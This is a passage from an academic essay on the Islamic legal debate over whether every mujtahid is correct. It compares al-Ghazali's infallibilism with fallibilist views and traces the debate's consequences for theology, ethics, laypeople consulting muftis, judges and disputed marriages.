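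An infallibilist could hold that the evidence about guardians allows more than one conclusion, but not every conclusion. Similarly, two historians may read the same letters and reach different, reasonable conclusions about why a minister resigned, while a third would be unreasonable to blame a plot that the letters rule out. On this view, each jurist would be correct in his reasoning as long as he reached a conclusion the evidence allows, and he would have a reason to study, because otherwise he might reach one it rules out.

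This is the most defensible answer, but it does not give al-Ghazali everything he wanted. The minister had a reason for resigning even if the letters do not reveal it, and a fallibilist can likewise say that God has a ruling even if the evidence does not reveal it. Evidence also has to be evidence *of* something. Where there is a text, the jurist can be looking for what the Prophet meant, and al-Ghazali accepts that the jurist may miss it. Where there is no text, it is hard to describe what the evidence supports without mentioning either God's ruling or the ruling He would have given. The argument shows that al-Ghazali cannot treat this as a real search and also hold that no opinion is better supported than another, though it does not prove that God has ruled on every case.

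### Whether the doctrine covers itself

Al-Shafi'i was a mujtahid by anyone's standards, and he concluded that jurists who disagree cannot all have found the truth. The doctrine that every mujtahid is correct therefore appears to refute itself, because it implies that he was correct about this, and so that not every mujtahid is correct.

Al-Ghazali can block the argument because he restricts infallibilism to probable questions and counts whether it is true as a definite question. This is consistent, just as a notice reading "all the rules on this list are optional" can be binding if it is not on the list.

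The restriction helps al-Ghazali only if he has conclusive proof, which Jughaim denies. If the question allows only probable answers, he seems committed to counting his critics as correct.

He could have avoided this problem by limiting the doctrine to rulings about acts. His theory explains how an act can be lawful for one jurist and unlawful for another, because God may address them differently. But whether God had a ruling on guardians before anyone thought about it is a fact about God, so it cannot be true for al-Shafi'i and false for al-Ghazali. With the doctrine limited in this way, an infallibilist could admit that it is itself only probable and accept that he may be wrong about it.

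This removes the self-refutation, but also much of the certainty that Zysow thought infallibilism was meant to restore. A jurist who considers the doctrine probably true can conclude only that there was probably no ruling on guardians for him to miss. He can still be certain that he should act on his opinion, but most fallibilists can be certain of this too.

The critics were equally confident. Ibn Taymiyya's treatise contains the saying that infallibilism begins in sophistry and ends in heresy. Its editor, Al Ibrahim, ascribes the saying to Abu Ishaq al-Isfara'ini (d. 1027), citing al-Juwayni's *Burhan*. The name appears in brackets, apparently as part of a phrase that Al Ibrahim restored. The ascription is interesting because al-Isfara'ini was himself an Ash'ari theologian. The Turkish study *Ebû İshâk el-İsferâyînî'nin Usûl Düşüncesi* counts him with al-Baqillani and Ibn Furak as one of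 three men who turned Ash'ari theology into a systematic school. In legal theory, however, he wanted to build on al-Shafi'i's views and opposed those who built on Ash'ari theology.

Ibn Taymiyya uses both "sophistry" and "heresy" for the idea that God orders people to believe things that have no reality. Neither word suits an opponent who has given a reasonable answer to a probable question. A critic who seriously means "heresy" must think that infallibilism contradicts a conclusive proof, and so agrees with al-Ghazali that the question is definite and disagrees only about the answer.

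### When the evidence balances

Suppose a jurist studies the guardian question for months and finds the two sides equally strong. On al-Ghazali's theory, God's ruling for a jurist is whatever answer the jurist finds most likely. God therefore seems to have no ruling for this jurist, even though the couple still want to know whether they are married.

Both camps usually advise a jurist to act on the opinion he finds stronger. Here he finds neither stronger, so each camp has to say what, if anything, underlies his opinions. In other writings that Al Ibrahim summarises, Ibn Taymiyya says that most scholars thought some indicators were stronger than others in themselves, and that a jurist must look for the stronger one. He says infallibilists thought that what seems likely varies only with people's circumstances and beliefs.

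A fallibilist who accepts Ibn Taymiyya's view can tell the jurist that he has probably missed something and should keep looking and talk to people who disagree with him. In the meantime, if the woman has not married yet, the jurist can be cautious and advise her to let her father contract the marriage, which would satisfy both schools. If she has already married without her father, no course is safe, because treating the marriage as valid may permit an unlawful union and treating it as void may separate a married couple.

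For an infallibilist such as al-Ghazali, there is no ruling to find, so it is less clear what the jurist should be cautious about. Al-Juwayni's extreme infallibilists let a jurist pick whichever answer he liked in every case. A moderate could allow this only when the evidence is evenly balanced. He might cite the siege of the Banu al-Nadir, another Jewish tribe of Medina, where the Muslims cut down some palm trees and left others standing. God said both were by His permission (59:5). Jughaim lists the verse among the infallibilists' proofs, since God approved two opposite acts. He also gives a fallibilist reply from Abu Ya'la, an eleventh-century Hanbali, that God had given the Prophet a choice from the beginning.

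Abu Ya'la's reply is persuasive, and it shows how a single ruling can permit opposite acts. Either camp could say that God allows a jurist to choose when he can find no difference. But a choice about marriage affects other people, as a choice about a palm tree may not. If the jurist is free to choose each time, he could tell one woman in the morning that she is married and another in the same position that afternoon that she is not. A fallibilist can say that one of these answers must be wrong, while an infallibilist would have to add a separate rule that jurists should be consistent.

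Fallibilists have a difficulty here too. If they insist that the evidence never really balances, they are making a claim about all legal evidence that nobody can check. If they admit that it sometimes does, then God has a ruling in those cases that the evidence doesn't favour, and they have returned to the buried-treasure view. Neither side has a complete answer, but fallibilists can better explain why a jurist who is stuck should keep looking.

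### Why jurists debated

Fallibilists also argued from the fact that jurists debate. If both sides are right, each is already following the truth, and they seem to have nothing left to argue about. In Jughaim's summary, al-Baji adds that the early generations agreed that debate was legitimate.

Formal disputation (*munazara*) later became an important part of a jurist's career. Youcef Soufi's *The Rise of Critical Islam* (2023) covers these debates from the tenth to the thirteenth century. According to Shehnaz Haqqani's summary of the book, they let a jurist show his skill, and he sometimes had to defend a position that he rejected or that contradicted his own school. Jurists also regarded debate as an act of piety and part of their effort to discover God's law. Soufi's examples include forced marriage and a woman's right to divorce, which people often assume were settled.

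An infallibilist can explain much of this. He agrees that a jurist errs if he stops inquiring too early or contradicts a conclusive text, and an opponent is likely to notice either mistake. A debate may also change what a jurist finds most likely, and so change God's ruling for him. Someone who has to defend a view he rejects gets practice and learns the view's strengths, whether or not infallibilism is true.

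An infallibilist has a harder time explaining why anyone should try to *persuade* his opponent. Once a Shafi'i and a Hanafi have both finished examining the evidence and know of no conclusive text, the Shafi'i has no reason to want the Hanafi to change his mind. If most disagreements are like the one al-Ghazali describes between Abu Bakr and 'Umar over stipends, a debate should end as soon as each side has explained its view.

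The practice of debate supports fallibilism only modestly. Jurists who debated in order to discover God's law seem to have assumed that it was there to be discovered, but this is not very strong evidence that they were right, since people can argue for years over a question that has no answer. The disputations also had other purposes, and a jurist who argued against his own opinion was not trying to persuade his opponent of what he himself believed.

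### How much of the dispute is about words

Both camps excuse the careful jurist and tell him to follow his conclusion, so their dispute might seem to be only about words. Ibn Taymiyya partly agreed, despite his talk of heresy. In a passage that Al Ibrahim quotes from another work, he says that God commands the right answer, but that a person sins by missing it only if he was able to find it. God still loves and rewards the right answer. He concludes that the dispute is verbal "in some places".

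A jurist may fail to follow a text that he could not have known about. Ibn Taymiyya would say that God ordered him to follow it but excuses him because he could not. Al-Ghazali would say that the text was only potentially a ruling for him. They agree that the text exists, that the jurist did not follow it and that he did nothing wrong, but they disagree about whether to call following it his duty.

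The word "correct" causes similar confusion because it has three senses. Mahmoud reports that al-Shawkani distinguished hitting the truth (*isaba*) from being right (*sawab*), and thought a jurist who had done what God asked of him could be right without hitting the truth. Mahmoud understands "every mujtahid is correct" in this second sense, and no moderate fallibilist would object to it. Ahmad ibn Hanbal held that when two men follow conflicting reports from the Prophet, the truth with God lies in one of them, but neither man should tell the other he is mistaken. Abu Ya'la took this to mean that neither can be *certain* of the other's mistake. Someone who heard only Ahmad's advice about how to speak might easily take him for an infallibilist.

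Even if the two camps agreed on what "ruling" and "correct" mean, they would still disagree about whether God has a ruling where no text exists. Fallibilists say that He does, and al-Ghazali denies it. The camps would also still disagree about whether one probable indicator can be stronger than another in itself, which affects what a jurist should do when he cannot decide.

Mahmoud quotes al-Jurjani (d. 1413), who wanted jurists asked about disputed law to answer that their own view is right but may be wrong, much the same formula that others ascribed to al-Shafi'i. Al-Ghazali could say this about marriage guardians if he meant only that he might have misunderstood the Prophet. But he could not sincerely say it about a question with no text once he had examined it fully.

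## Which questions the doctrines cover, from law to theology and ethics

Al-Ghazali thought that a careful jurist could not be wrong about a question with no scriptural text, but he and nearly all other infallibilists did not extend this to theologians. If one theologian concludes that God created the world and another that it has always existed, one of them is wrong, however hard he searched.

Poya (1998), in *"Iğtihād" und Glaubensfreiheit*, a German study of ijtihad and freedom of belief, lists three kinds of question that al-Ghazali counted as definite. Some are theological, such as whether God exists and whether He sends prophets. Others concern the principles of legal theory, such as the authority of consensus. The rest are rules of law with conclusive proof, such as the duty to pray five times a day. Al-Ghazali held that anyone who errs on these questions sins, and that a person who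 denies prophethood, or a rule as well known as the duty to pray, is also an unbeliever.

### Facts that do not follow opinions

Al-Ghazali explains the limit in a passage that Abd al-Fattah al-Yafi'i (2016) quotes in *Hal yu'dhar al-mukhti' fi al-i'tiqad?* ("Is someone who errs in belief excused?"). He argues that God can forbid carrion to one man and permit it to another, but does not assign the age of the world to anyone. Belief follows such facts rather than determining them.

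The tenth-century Hanafi al-Jassas had a similar test, which al-Yafi'i also quotes. He asked what God could have laid down in a text. God could have given different people different legal duties, so He can also let them arrive at different duties by ijtihad. But He could not have told some people to believe that He compels human actions and others to believe that He does not, because one group would have to believe something false.

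Both arguments depend on what a question is about, not on how strong the evidence is. Muslim theologians disagreed, for example, about whether believers will see God in the next life, and each side had verses to cite. Even if none of those verses is conclusive, believers either will see God or will not. The strength of the evidence matters for a separate issue, whether someone who reached the wrong answer had a fair chance of reaching the right one. Writers on legal theory often confused these two issues when they discussed al-'Anbari and al-Jahiz, the two men usually named as early dissenters from the majority view of theology.

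### Al-'Anbari and the opposed schools of theology

The slogan "every mujtahid is correct" goes back to al-'Anbari (d. around 785), a Basran judge who lived through the early disputes about free will. According to IslamOnline, he said that the Qur'an supports both the view that people choose their actions and the view that God compels them, since a single verse may have two opposite meanings. When asked about the two parties, he said that both were correct, and that one had honoured God's greatness while the other had kept Him free of any fault.

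Ibn Qutayba (d. 889), who was hostile to al-'Anbari, reports more of his sayings, which al-Yafi'i reproduces. Muslims disagreed about whether an adulterer is still a believer, and al-'Anbari said that both those who called him a believer and those who called him an unbeliever were correct. He also said that 'Ali obeyed God in fighting the Companions Talha and al-Zubayr, and that they obeyed God in fighting him. Ibn Qutayba thought these views plainly contradictory.

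Later scholars found the position so strange that many doubted he had meant it. Poya distinguishes four versions:

- Every sincere searcher finds a truth of his own, whatever his religion.
- The same holds, but only for Muslims who disagree with one another.
- There is one truth, but God requires people only to search for it, so everyone who searches is correct.
- There is one truth, and a sincere person who misses it is mistaken but does not sin.

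Fakhr al-Din al-Razi chose an interpretation close to the last. He said that al-'Anbari must have meant only that the searcher does not sin, not that opposed beliefs all match reality, which everyone can see is impossible. The Twelver jurist al-'Allama al-Hilli, in a passage that Namazi quotes, understood al-'Anbari in the same way. Ibn Taymiyya went further and said that anyone who attributed the literal view to a Muslim scholar had misunderstood him. He added that it was right to refute the view even though nobody held it.

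One saying in Ibn Qutayba's report supports a milder reading. Al-'Anbari said that a person is correct whether he says that a killer is in Hell or in Paradise, or suspends judgement, because God requires him to say what he has concluded and does not require him to know the unseen. Al-Shafi'i, who was not an infallibilist in al-Ghazali's sense, said much the same about jurists. The remark about the Qur'an is harder to read this way, because there al-'Anbari seems to call the two doctrines themselves sound.

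The evidence also suggests that al-'Anbari meant his view to apply only to Muslims. All the examples above come from disputes among Muslims, and al-Subki, a fourteenth-century Shafi'i, pointed out that nobody had reported similar remarks about Jews or Christians. Al-Yafi'i is less sure, noting that al-Jassas and another critic, Abu Ya'la, argued against al-'Anbari with examples on which Muslims agree, such as God's existence and the Prophet's truthfulness. But critics often push a view to an extreme to show that it is absurd, so their examples are weak evidence of what al-'Anbari believed.

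Al-'Anbari may also have changed his mind. The hadith scholar Ibn Mahdi recalled correcting him on a question at a funeral. Al-'Anbari bowed his head for a while, then withdrew his answer and said that he would rather be a tail in the truth than a head in falsehood. Some writers took this to mean that he had retracted his infallibilism, but al-Yafi'i observes that the question in the story is unidentified.

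Al-Ghazali answered both the literal version of al-'Anbari's view and the version limited to Muslims. He asked how the world could both have a beginning and have none, and how the Qur'an could be both created and eternal. He thought the view worse than sophistry, because the sophists denied that there was any truth, while al-'Anbari accepted that truth existed but made it depend on what people believed. Al-Ghazali also said that even revelation could not have made the view true.

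Poya reports a partial defence by al-Shahrastani, a twelfth-century historian of religions. People who call the Qur'an created mean its letters and written words, while their opponents mean something else, so both can be right. This defence works only where the two sides misunderstand each other, so it doesn't help with free will if both are asking whether God compels the same human action.

### Al-Jahiz and the sincere unbeliever

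The Mu'tazili theologian al-Jahiz (d. 868 or 869) held a more modest view. According to al-Ghazali, he taught that Jews, Christians and materialists sin if they reject Islam while believing it to be true, but that God excuses those who have inquired and been unable to reach the truth.

Al-Jahiz was therefore a fallibilist about theology. He treated the sincere unbeliever much as al-Shafi'i treated the jurist who misses God's ruling, though al-Shafi'i also promised the jurist a reward. According to IslamOnline, al-Ghazali called al-'Anbari's view worse than al-Jahiz's, because al-Jahiz at least admitted that only one party was right, but al-Razi made no distinction between the two views.

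Poya found no text in which either man states his own view and had to rely on their opponents' accounts. Extracts from a legal treatise by al-Jahiz have since been found in a work by Abu al-Qasim al-Balkhi, and *Nouveaux fragments de Kitāb al-futyā d'al-Ǧāḥiẓ dans les Maqālāt d'Abū al-Qāsim al-Balḫī* translates them into French.

Al-Ghazali conceded that God could have excused sincere unbelievers, so he could not accuse al-Jahiz of contradicting himself. But he argued that revelation and consensus show that God did not excuse them. In his account, God blamed unbelievers for their beliefs and called on them to accept Islam, and the early Muslims fought those who refused without first asking who was stubborn and who was sincere. Al-Amidi argued the same way.

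Poya sets out the reply that legal theorists attributed to al-'Anbari and al-Jahiz. In this reply, the texts that condemn unbelievers refer to stubborn ones, and God does not demand the impossible, since He says in the Qur'an (2:286) that He charges nobody beyond his capacity. If a person has searched as hard as he can and still does not believe, God can ask nothing more of him.

The argument from war is weak. An army cannot examine each opponent's conscience, and people may fight an enemy whom God will later forgive. Wahba al-Zuhayli, a modern Syrian jurist who otherwise repeats the classical case almost word for word, omits this argument. The verses of blame are better evidence, but they settle the matter only if they cover people who searched honestly and failed. Al-Ghazali himself was more lenient in *Faysal al-tafriqa*, his book on when Muslims may call one another unbelievers. There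 he excuses people who have never heard of the Prophet, people who have heard only lies about him, and people who die while still investigating Islam. These excuses do not cover the person al-Jahiz had most clearly in mind, who completes his investigation and is not convinced.

### Al-Qummi and the fate of people with false beliefs

Mirza al-Qummi connects the legal question with the afterlife in his work of legal theory, *al-Qawanin al-muhkama*, and Anchassi and Gleave present his discussion as an example of how a largely legal dispute came to bear on salvation. If God excuses a jurist who misses the right ruling after an honest search, Muslims have to explain why He would punish a person who misses the right religion after an equally honest search.

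Infallibilism about law does not help this person, because Muhammad either was a prophet or was not, so there was a truth to miss. Only the fallibilist's distinction between error and sin could help him. The problem is therefore a natural one for a Twelver such as al-Qummi, since Twelvers were already fallibilists about both law and theology. The permission to act on an apparent rule in law does not extend to prophethood, because no one may validly believe in a merely apparent prophet.

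The earlier Twelver al-Hilli held that God made it a duty to seek knowledge about rational questions and provided proof of the answers, so a person who gets one wrong has not yet fulfilled that duty. Al-Jassas had argued similarly that nobody who turns away from God's proofs can be correct. This explains why theologians could be harsher about creed than about law. A jurist may lack a report that has been lost for centuries, but the proofs of God's existence are supposed to be available to anyone who thinks.

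However, a proof can be conclusive without convincing everyone who studies it honestly. We would not say that a student who works through a valid geometry proof and fails to follow it has done wrong. Al-Hilli therefore also needs the premise that anyone who searches properly will succeed. The strict fallibilists made the same assumption about law, and most jurists rejected their conclusion. Ibn Taymiyya held that God forgives the Muslim community its errors about creed as well as law. He noted that the early generations had disputed many such questions without accusing particular opponents of unbelief or sin.

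Poya hopes to base a Muslim doctrine of religious freedom on the third version of al-'Anbari's view, in which God asks people only to search. He prefers it to al-Jahiz's view because it does not treat other beliefs as mistaken, though he admits that classical scholars never accepted it. The advantage seems small, since the third version also holds that only one religion is true, so a Muslim who accepts it must still think that a Christian is wrong about Muhammad. Under either view, the Christian is free of blame because he searched honestly.

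### Where moral questions fall

Al-Ghazali's contrast between facts and rulings leaves it unclear whether an ethical claim such as "it is wrong to punish an innocent person" belongs with facts such as "the world had a beginning" or with rulings such as "this drink is forbidden". Mu'tazilis and Ash'aris gave different answers because they disagreed about what makes an act wrong.

Mu'tazilis held that anyone of sound mind knows, without revelation, that injustice and ingratitude to someone who has helped you are evil. They pointed out that people who deny all revelation also condemn injustice. On this view, not even God's command could make injustice good. Basic moral questions therefore fail al-Jassas's test for ijtihad in the same way as questions about God. No text could make punishing the innocent just for one person and unjust for another, so anyone who approves of it is wrong.

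Ash'aris replied that people call acts good when they suit their purposes, and mistake this for a quality of the acts themselves. In *al-Mustasfa*, al-Ghazali gives the example of a man who knows where a prophet is hiding from a murderer. If the man can save the prophet only by lying, he ought to lie, so lying cannot be evil in itself. If an act is wrong only because God has forbidden it, ethical questions belong with legal ones.

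Abu Hashim al-Jubba'i, a Mu'tazili infallibilist, could therefore consistently hold that two jurists who disagree about marriage guardians are both correct, but that only one side can be correct about punishing the innocent. He thought that reason cannot discover most of the detailed rules of worship and contract, and he needed the benefit to vary with a jurist's opinion only for those rules. But a judge who flogs an innocent man does him the same injustice whatever the judge believes about flogging the innocent.

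The boundary is harder to draw when people agree on the principle but not on how it applies. Suppose two jurists agree that cheating is unjust, but disagree about whether a seller cheats if he says nothing about a defect the buyer could have noticed. If silence wrongs the buyer, it does so whatever the jurists think. A Mu'tazili who wants to call both jurists correct has to show that neither ruling would allow an injustice, which will often be difficult in the law of sales and injuries.

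Al-Ghazali would also say that a person who approves of murder is wrong, but only because God has conclusively forbidden murder. Without revelation there would be no ruling on it. Whether good and evil depend on God's command is a theological question, so he thought it had one correct answer and that the Mu'tazilis had got it wrong. He was therefore a fallibilist about the nature of morality and about moral rules with conclusive proof. He treated moral questions without such proof as probable legal questions, so two careful people who answer one differently are both correct.

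The doctrine that every mujtahid is correct is hard to accept when lives are at stake. Poya recounts al-Ghazali's case of an enemy army that shelters behind Muslim captives. If the Muslims attack, they will kill captives, whom the Qur'an forbids them to kill (4:92–93). If they hold back, the enemy will overrun and kill them all. Al-Ghazali allows a jurist to permit the attack, provided it is certainly necessary for the good of the whole community. If the necessity is clear but two jurists still disagree about permitting the attack, al-Ghazali has to say that both are correct, as long as he considers the remaining question a matter of probability. A Mu'tazili would insist that killing the captives is either unjust or not.

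Al-Ghazali's position is less stark in practice, because he thought the law protects five goods: religion, life, reason, offspring and property. A jurist who weighs the captives' lives against everyone else's therefore cannot simply decide as he likes. But he seems to be asking which choice better protects something valuable, much as a Mu'tazili would. Moustafa (2024), in *The theology of the Mustaṣfā*, reports Zysow's criticism that the Ash'aris had to compromise their view of ethical value to make room for analogy in law, but thinks that al-Ghazali made his law and theology consistent. An Ash'ari can answer Zysow that jurists learned from revelation which goods God protects, and did not find the value of these goods in the acts themselves. He would still have to explain how two jurists can weigh the same lives and reach opposite conclusions without either weighing them badly.

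## What follows for laypeople, judges and disputants

Most people who live by Islamic law are not mujtahids. They ask a mufti, a jurist who answers legal questions, and his answer is called a fatwa. Suppose the woman of thirty in the guardian case had asked two qualified muftis before her wedding, and one said she could contract the marriage herself while the other said her father had to do it. She couldn't settle the question by studying the report about guardians, because she has never learned to judge a chain of transmission.

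She has several options, and each doctrine, taken by itself, gives more support to some than to others.

| What she could do | If only one answer is right | If both answers are right |
|---|---|---|
| Choose freely | Weak support, since she may choose the wrong answer | Strong support, since neither answer is wrong |
| Follow the more learned mufti | Strong support, since he is likelier to have found God's ruling | Weak support, since his learning only makes carelessness less likely |
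| Take the stricter answer | Some support, if a mistaken permission would do more harm than needless caution | No support |
| Take the easier answer | No support | Permission to take it, but no reason to prefer it |
| Satisfy both muftis | Strong support, where she can do it | Weak support |

Some infallibilists let laypeople choose between scholars, and some fallibilists sent them to the better scholar, as this reasoning implies they should. But the infallibilist al-Ghazali told laypeople to follow the better scholar, and several fallibilists let them choose.

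### Al-Ghazali's rule against choosing by appetite

Towards the end of *al-Mustasfa*, al-Ghazali lets a layperson consult any mufti she knows to be learned and honest, because the Companions never made people take all their questions to Abu Bakr and 'Umar. If two muftis she considers equals give her conflicting answers, she should go back to both, tell them that they disagree, and ask what she should do. If both tell her to choose, or both advise caution, she does as they say. If each insists on his own answer, she may choose, since she has to do something and has no reason to prefer either man.

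But if she thinks one mufti is more learned, al-Ghazali says she must follow him. Al-Baqillani, also an infallibilist, had let her choose in this case too. He reasoned that the less learned mufti's answer would have been good enough if there had been no other mufti in town, and that the presence of a more learned mufti does not make that answer worse.

Al-Ghazali had two reasons for disagreeing. First, even infallibilists count it an error to overlook a conclusive text or stop investigating too soon, and a more learned mufti is less likely to do either. Second, he thought God required people to follow what they believe to be more likely so that they would not simply follow their appetites, as animals do. A person who picks the most pleasant answer to each question from among the schools is no longer obeying anyone. He therefore allowed free choice only when no rule was available to restrain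 it.

Al-Ghazali's point about carelessness has limited force. If the woman knows that both muftis have studied all the relevant texts, an infallibilist has little reason to care which of them is more learned. His point about discipline still applies in that case, but it does not explain why she should follow the more learned mufti, since a rule to follow the older one would restrain her appetite equally well. He therefore needs the point about discipline to show that she should follow some rule, and the point about carelessness to show which rule.

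Al-Ghazali was just as strict with scholars who were not mujtahids. In a fatwa translated on the website Splendid Pearls, he says that such a scholar must follow the imam whose school he believes to be more correct, and may not adopt whichever position seems best to him. An infallibilist cannot easily say that one school is more correct than another on probable questions, so al-Ghazali presumably meant that the school's founder made fewer mistakes of the kinds that infallibilists recognise.

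### Fallibilists who let people choose

Abu Ishaq al-Shirazi (d. 1083), a Shafi'i who believed in one right answer, let a layperson with two conflicting fatwas follow either. He argued that comparing muftis is a kind of ijtihad, which laypeople have no duty to perform. Some of his fellow Shafi'is told the layperson to take the stricter answer because the truth is heavy. Al-Shirazi replied that the truth may equally lie in the lighter answer, and that God says He wants ease for people (Qur'an 2:185). Al-Amidi, who also believed in one right answer, let people consult a less learned mufti when a more learned one was available. He admitted that he would have preferred to require the more learned mufti if the Companions had not allowed this.

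Fallibilists can consistently hold that a layperson may follow any qualified mufti. They already believe that a jurist does his duty by acting on a conclusion that may be wrong, and God could likewise have told laypeople to act on any qualified mufti's answer, even though some answers are wrong.

Al-Shirazi's own argument is less convincing. The woman can compare muftis without weighing proofs. She may know that one has taught law for forty years and that the other takes difficult questions to him. People choose doctors this way without studying medicine. If there is a right answer and she can improve her chance of acting on it with so little effort, it is hard to see why she shouldn't. Free choice is easier to defend when she knows nothing that separates the two muftis.

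Modern muftis also give conflicting advice on what a layperson should do when scholars disagree. IslamOnline's *Our Attitude Toward Differences Among Scholars* directs the layperson to the more knowledgeable and pious mufti for a fallibilist reason, that he is more likely to be close to the truth. IslamQA's *Should the easier fatwa be followed?* tells a person who trusts several scholars equally that he may not take the easier opinion and should be determined to follow the truth even if it is bitter.

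In IslamOnline's *Dealing with Conflicting Fatwas*, the Azhar scholar Abdul-Majeed Subh tells the questioner to compare the scholars' evidence and then follow her sincere conscience. The Egyptian jurist Yusuf al-Qaradawi also tells her to take the opinion she believes in good conscience to be sound. Subh's advice is hard to follow, because someone who could compare the evidence properly would have little need for a mufti. Her conscience can help her notice when she likes an answer only because it is convenient, but she cannot use it to determine whether a report about the Prophet is authentic.

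### The most learned mujtahid in Twelver law

Twelver jurists turned the preference for learning into a general duty. As Encyclopaedia Iranica explains, each layperson must follow the most learned mujtahid of the day. She may judge who that is if she is competent, and otherwise she relies on reputation. If several mujtahids are equally qualified, she may choose among them. If one knows most about worship and another about contracts, she may follow each in his field.

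Once a layperson has chosen a mujtahid, she may not move to another unless hers is no longer the most learned or has become unfit in some other way. Except on matters too clear to need an expert, anything she does without a mujtahid's guidance may be invalid. These rules make it hard for her to choose a different mujtahid for each question according to whose answer is most convenient.

The rule fits Twelver fallibilism well, since the most learned jurist probably has the best chance of finding the actual ruling. But fallibilism does not explain every part of it. A layperson who discovered that her mujtahid had misread a report could get closer to the truth by not following him on that question, yet the rule would not normally let her do so. Twelvers also disagree about whether she may follow a mujtahid who has died, even though death does not make his arguments less likely to be right. Many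 allow her to continue with one she followed in his lifetime, preferably with a living mujtahid's approval. Al-Qummi, who thought that jurists had to rely on probability in general because certainty was no longer available, was willing to consider giving dead mujtahids full standing as guides.

A layperson can sometimes avoid choosing between credible views by satisfying all of them, as when a woman lets her father contract her marriage. Iranica notes, however, that jurists produced these views by ijtihad, and that a layperson needs a mujtahid to tell her how to be cautious properly. If she tries to satisfy two schools she does not understand, she may easily miss a condition that one of them imposes.

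### Keeping to one school

Many Sunni jurists required people to keep to one school so that they would not simply choose the rulings they liked. Rahman's *Imām al-Shāṭibī's Views on Divergences in Juristic Opinions* presents the fourteenth-century Maliki al-Shatibi's case for following one school in its entirety. Al-Shatibi held that God's law has one answer to each question, however much jurists disagree. He argued that a layperson with two conflicting fatwas should not pick the one she likes, just as a mujtahid cannot do so with two conflicting indicators. If she could, every duty that jurists dispute would become optional for her.

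Al-Shatibi began from fallibilism, but an infallibilist could accept most of this. Al-Ghazali made the same comparison between fatwas and indicators, and he was just as worried about people doing as they pleased. According to Usmani's *Issuing a Fatwa on the Ruling of Another Madhhab*, jurists imposed the duty to keep to one imam as a precaution, to stop people from following their desires. A person can accept this duty without believing that their imam is right more often than the others.

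In a treatise later published in a Saudi legal journal, the Egyptian Hanafi al-Shurunbulali (2014), who died in 1659, allowed people to move between schools on three conditions. They could not combine the schools in a way that violated consensus, they had to believe that the scholar they followed had merit rather than follow him blindly, and they could not seek out concessions, the easiest rulings of each school. He argued against jurists who allowed people to collect concessions even when this meant combining rulings from several schools.

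Marriage law shows why he worried about people combining rulings from different schools. Hanafis let a woman marry without a guardian but require witnesses to the contract. Malikis require a guardian but do not need the witnesses to be present at the contract. A couple who took the more lenient rule from each school could marry with neither a guardian nor witnesses, and both schools would call the contract void. Infallibilism does not help this couple, because although the jurist behind each rule was correct on al-Ghazali's view, no mujtahid concluded that the two rules could be combined.

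### Two spouses who are both mujtahids

Laypeople can change muftis, but mujtahids have to act on their own conclusions. Critics of infallibilism therefore asked what happens when a husband and wife are both mujtahids and disagree about their marriage.

Suppose the husband is a Shafi'i and the wife a Hanafi. He tells her "you are separated", intending a divorce, and a week later he takes her back. Shafi'is count these words as a revocable divorce, so the husband can resume the marriage during the wife's waiting period, which usually lasts about three months. Hanafis hold that the words end the marriage at once and that the couple would need a new contract to remarry. The two therefore disagree about whether they are still married.

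For an infallibilist, both spouses are correct, so God allows the husband to live with his wife and forbids her to live with him. The critics thought this result absurd. Al-Ghazali can avoid a formal contradiction by saying that God has addressed two different people, but the couple still don't know whether she should go home.

Al-Ghazali replied that fallibilists have the same problem. They think one spouse is wrong about God's ruling, but they tell each to act on the conclusion he or she honestly reached. The husband still has to treat the woman as his wife, and she still has to refuse him. Knowing that one of them is mistaken does not help either spouse, since each thinks it is the other.

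This reply is correct, because the deadlock comes from something both camps accept. Both also resolve it the same way, by sending the couple to a judge whose decision binds them. Al-Razi explains in *al-Mahsul* that people who disagree about money can agree to split it, but a couple cannot compromise on whether they are divorced. He requires the couple to choose an arbitrator if there is no judge, and requires a husband who is himself a judge to appoint someone else to hear the case.

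The spouses obey the judge because his office gives him the authority to end disputes, even though he may well know less law than either of them. Jurists disagreed about whether he must also be a mujtahid. According to Iranica, the Zaydis were divided, while al-Shawkani said that appointing a judge who merely follows others amounts to licensing him to judge by a false god. Iran's constitutional law of 1907 reserved judicial office in Islamic cases for qualified mujtahids.

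Suppose the judge decides that the marriage continues. An infallibilist can say that the wife's situation has changed. God tells people to obey a judge in disputed matters, so His ruling for her is now that she is married. A fallibilist has more to explain, because God's ruling on the husband's words existed before the judge heard the case. If the judge missed that ruling, the wife may now have to live with a man who is not really her husband.

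A fallibilist could answer that God has authorised judges to settle such questions, so she does no wrong by obeying. He could also make the stronger claim that the judge's decree itself makes them married. Abu Hanifa, whom the Hanafis generally counted as a fallibilist, held that a decree about marriage or divorce can take effect before God even if the witnesses lied, provided the judge did not know they had lied. Most jurists rejected this view. A fallibilist can reject it too and still accept something similar where the parties disagree only about the law.

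If the couple want to stay together, they may not need a judge, because they can make a new marriage contract. The wife will regard it as a second marriage and the husband as unnecessary, but neither will be doing anything their own school prohibits. They need a judge only if one of them wants to leave.

A version of the guardian case is harder for infallibilists. A woman marries a Hanafi without a guardian. Her father considers the marriage void and marries her to a Shafi'i. Each man has good reason, by the standards of his own school, to think he is her husband, but no school lets a woman have two husbands. A fallibilist can say that only one is her husband and that the judge must try to find out which. An infallibilist seems to have to say that she is lawful to both until a judge intervenes. The infallibilist could answer that neither man may live with her while the other has a claim,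 but then being correct about the marriage does not entitle either man to act as her husband.

### When the jurist changes his mind

Jughaim says that a jurist who finds a stronger argument should withdraw his old fatwa without delay, and quotes Malik's praise of 'Umar as the quickest of the Companions to change his mind when he heard the truth. But people may already have married, divorced or sold property relying on the old opinion.

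Under Islamic law, a wife can pay to be released from her marriage. Jurists disagree about whether this release, called *khul'*, is a divorce or an annulment. The difference matters because a man who has divorced the same woman three times may not remarry her until she has married someone else. Al-Ghazali considers a mujtahid who believes that *khul'* is an annulment. He and his wife separate this way three times, and he marries her again each time. He then becomes convinced that *khul'* is a divorce. Al-Ghazali says that he must leave her, since he may not live with a woman he now believes is unlawful to him.

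The two camps explain this differently. An infallibilist says the last marriage was lawful until the husband changed his mind. A fallibilist who agrees with his new opinion says it was never valid, but that God excuses him for the years he spent in it. The difference has few practical effects. For example, jurists generally treat children as legitimate if their parents honestly believed they were married, so even a fallibilist need not disinherit the couple's children.

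Al-Ghazali was less sure about a layperson who married on a mufti's advice if the mufti later changes his mind. He concluded that the layperson must leave the marriage too, just as someone who relies on another person for the direction of prayer must turn if his guide changes direction during the prayer. The comparison only partly supports his conclusion, because ending a marriage when someone else reconsiders a text is a far greater burden than turning round in prayer.

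### Why earlier judgments stand

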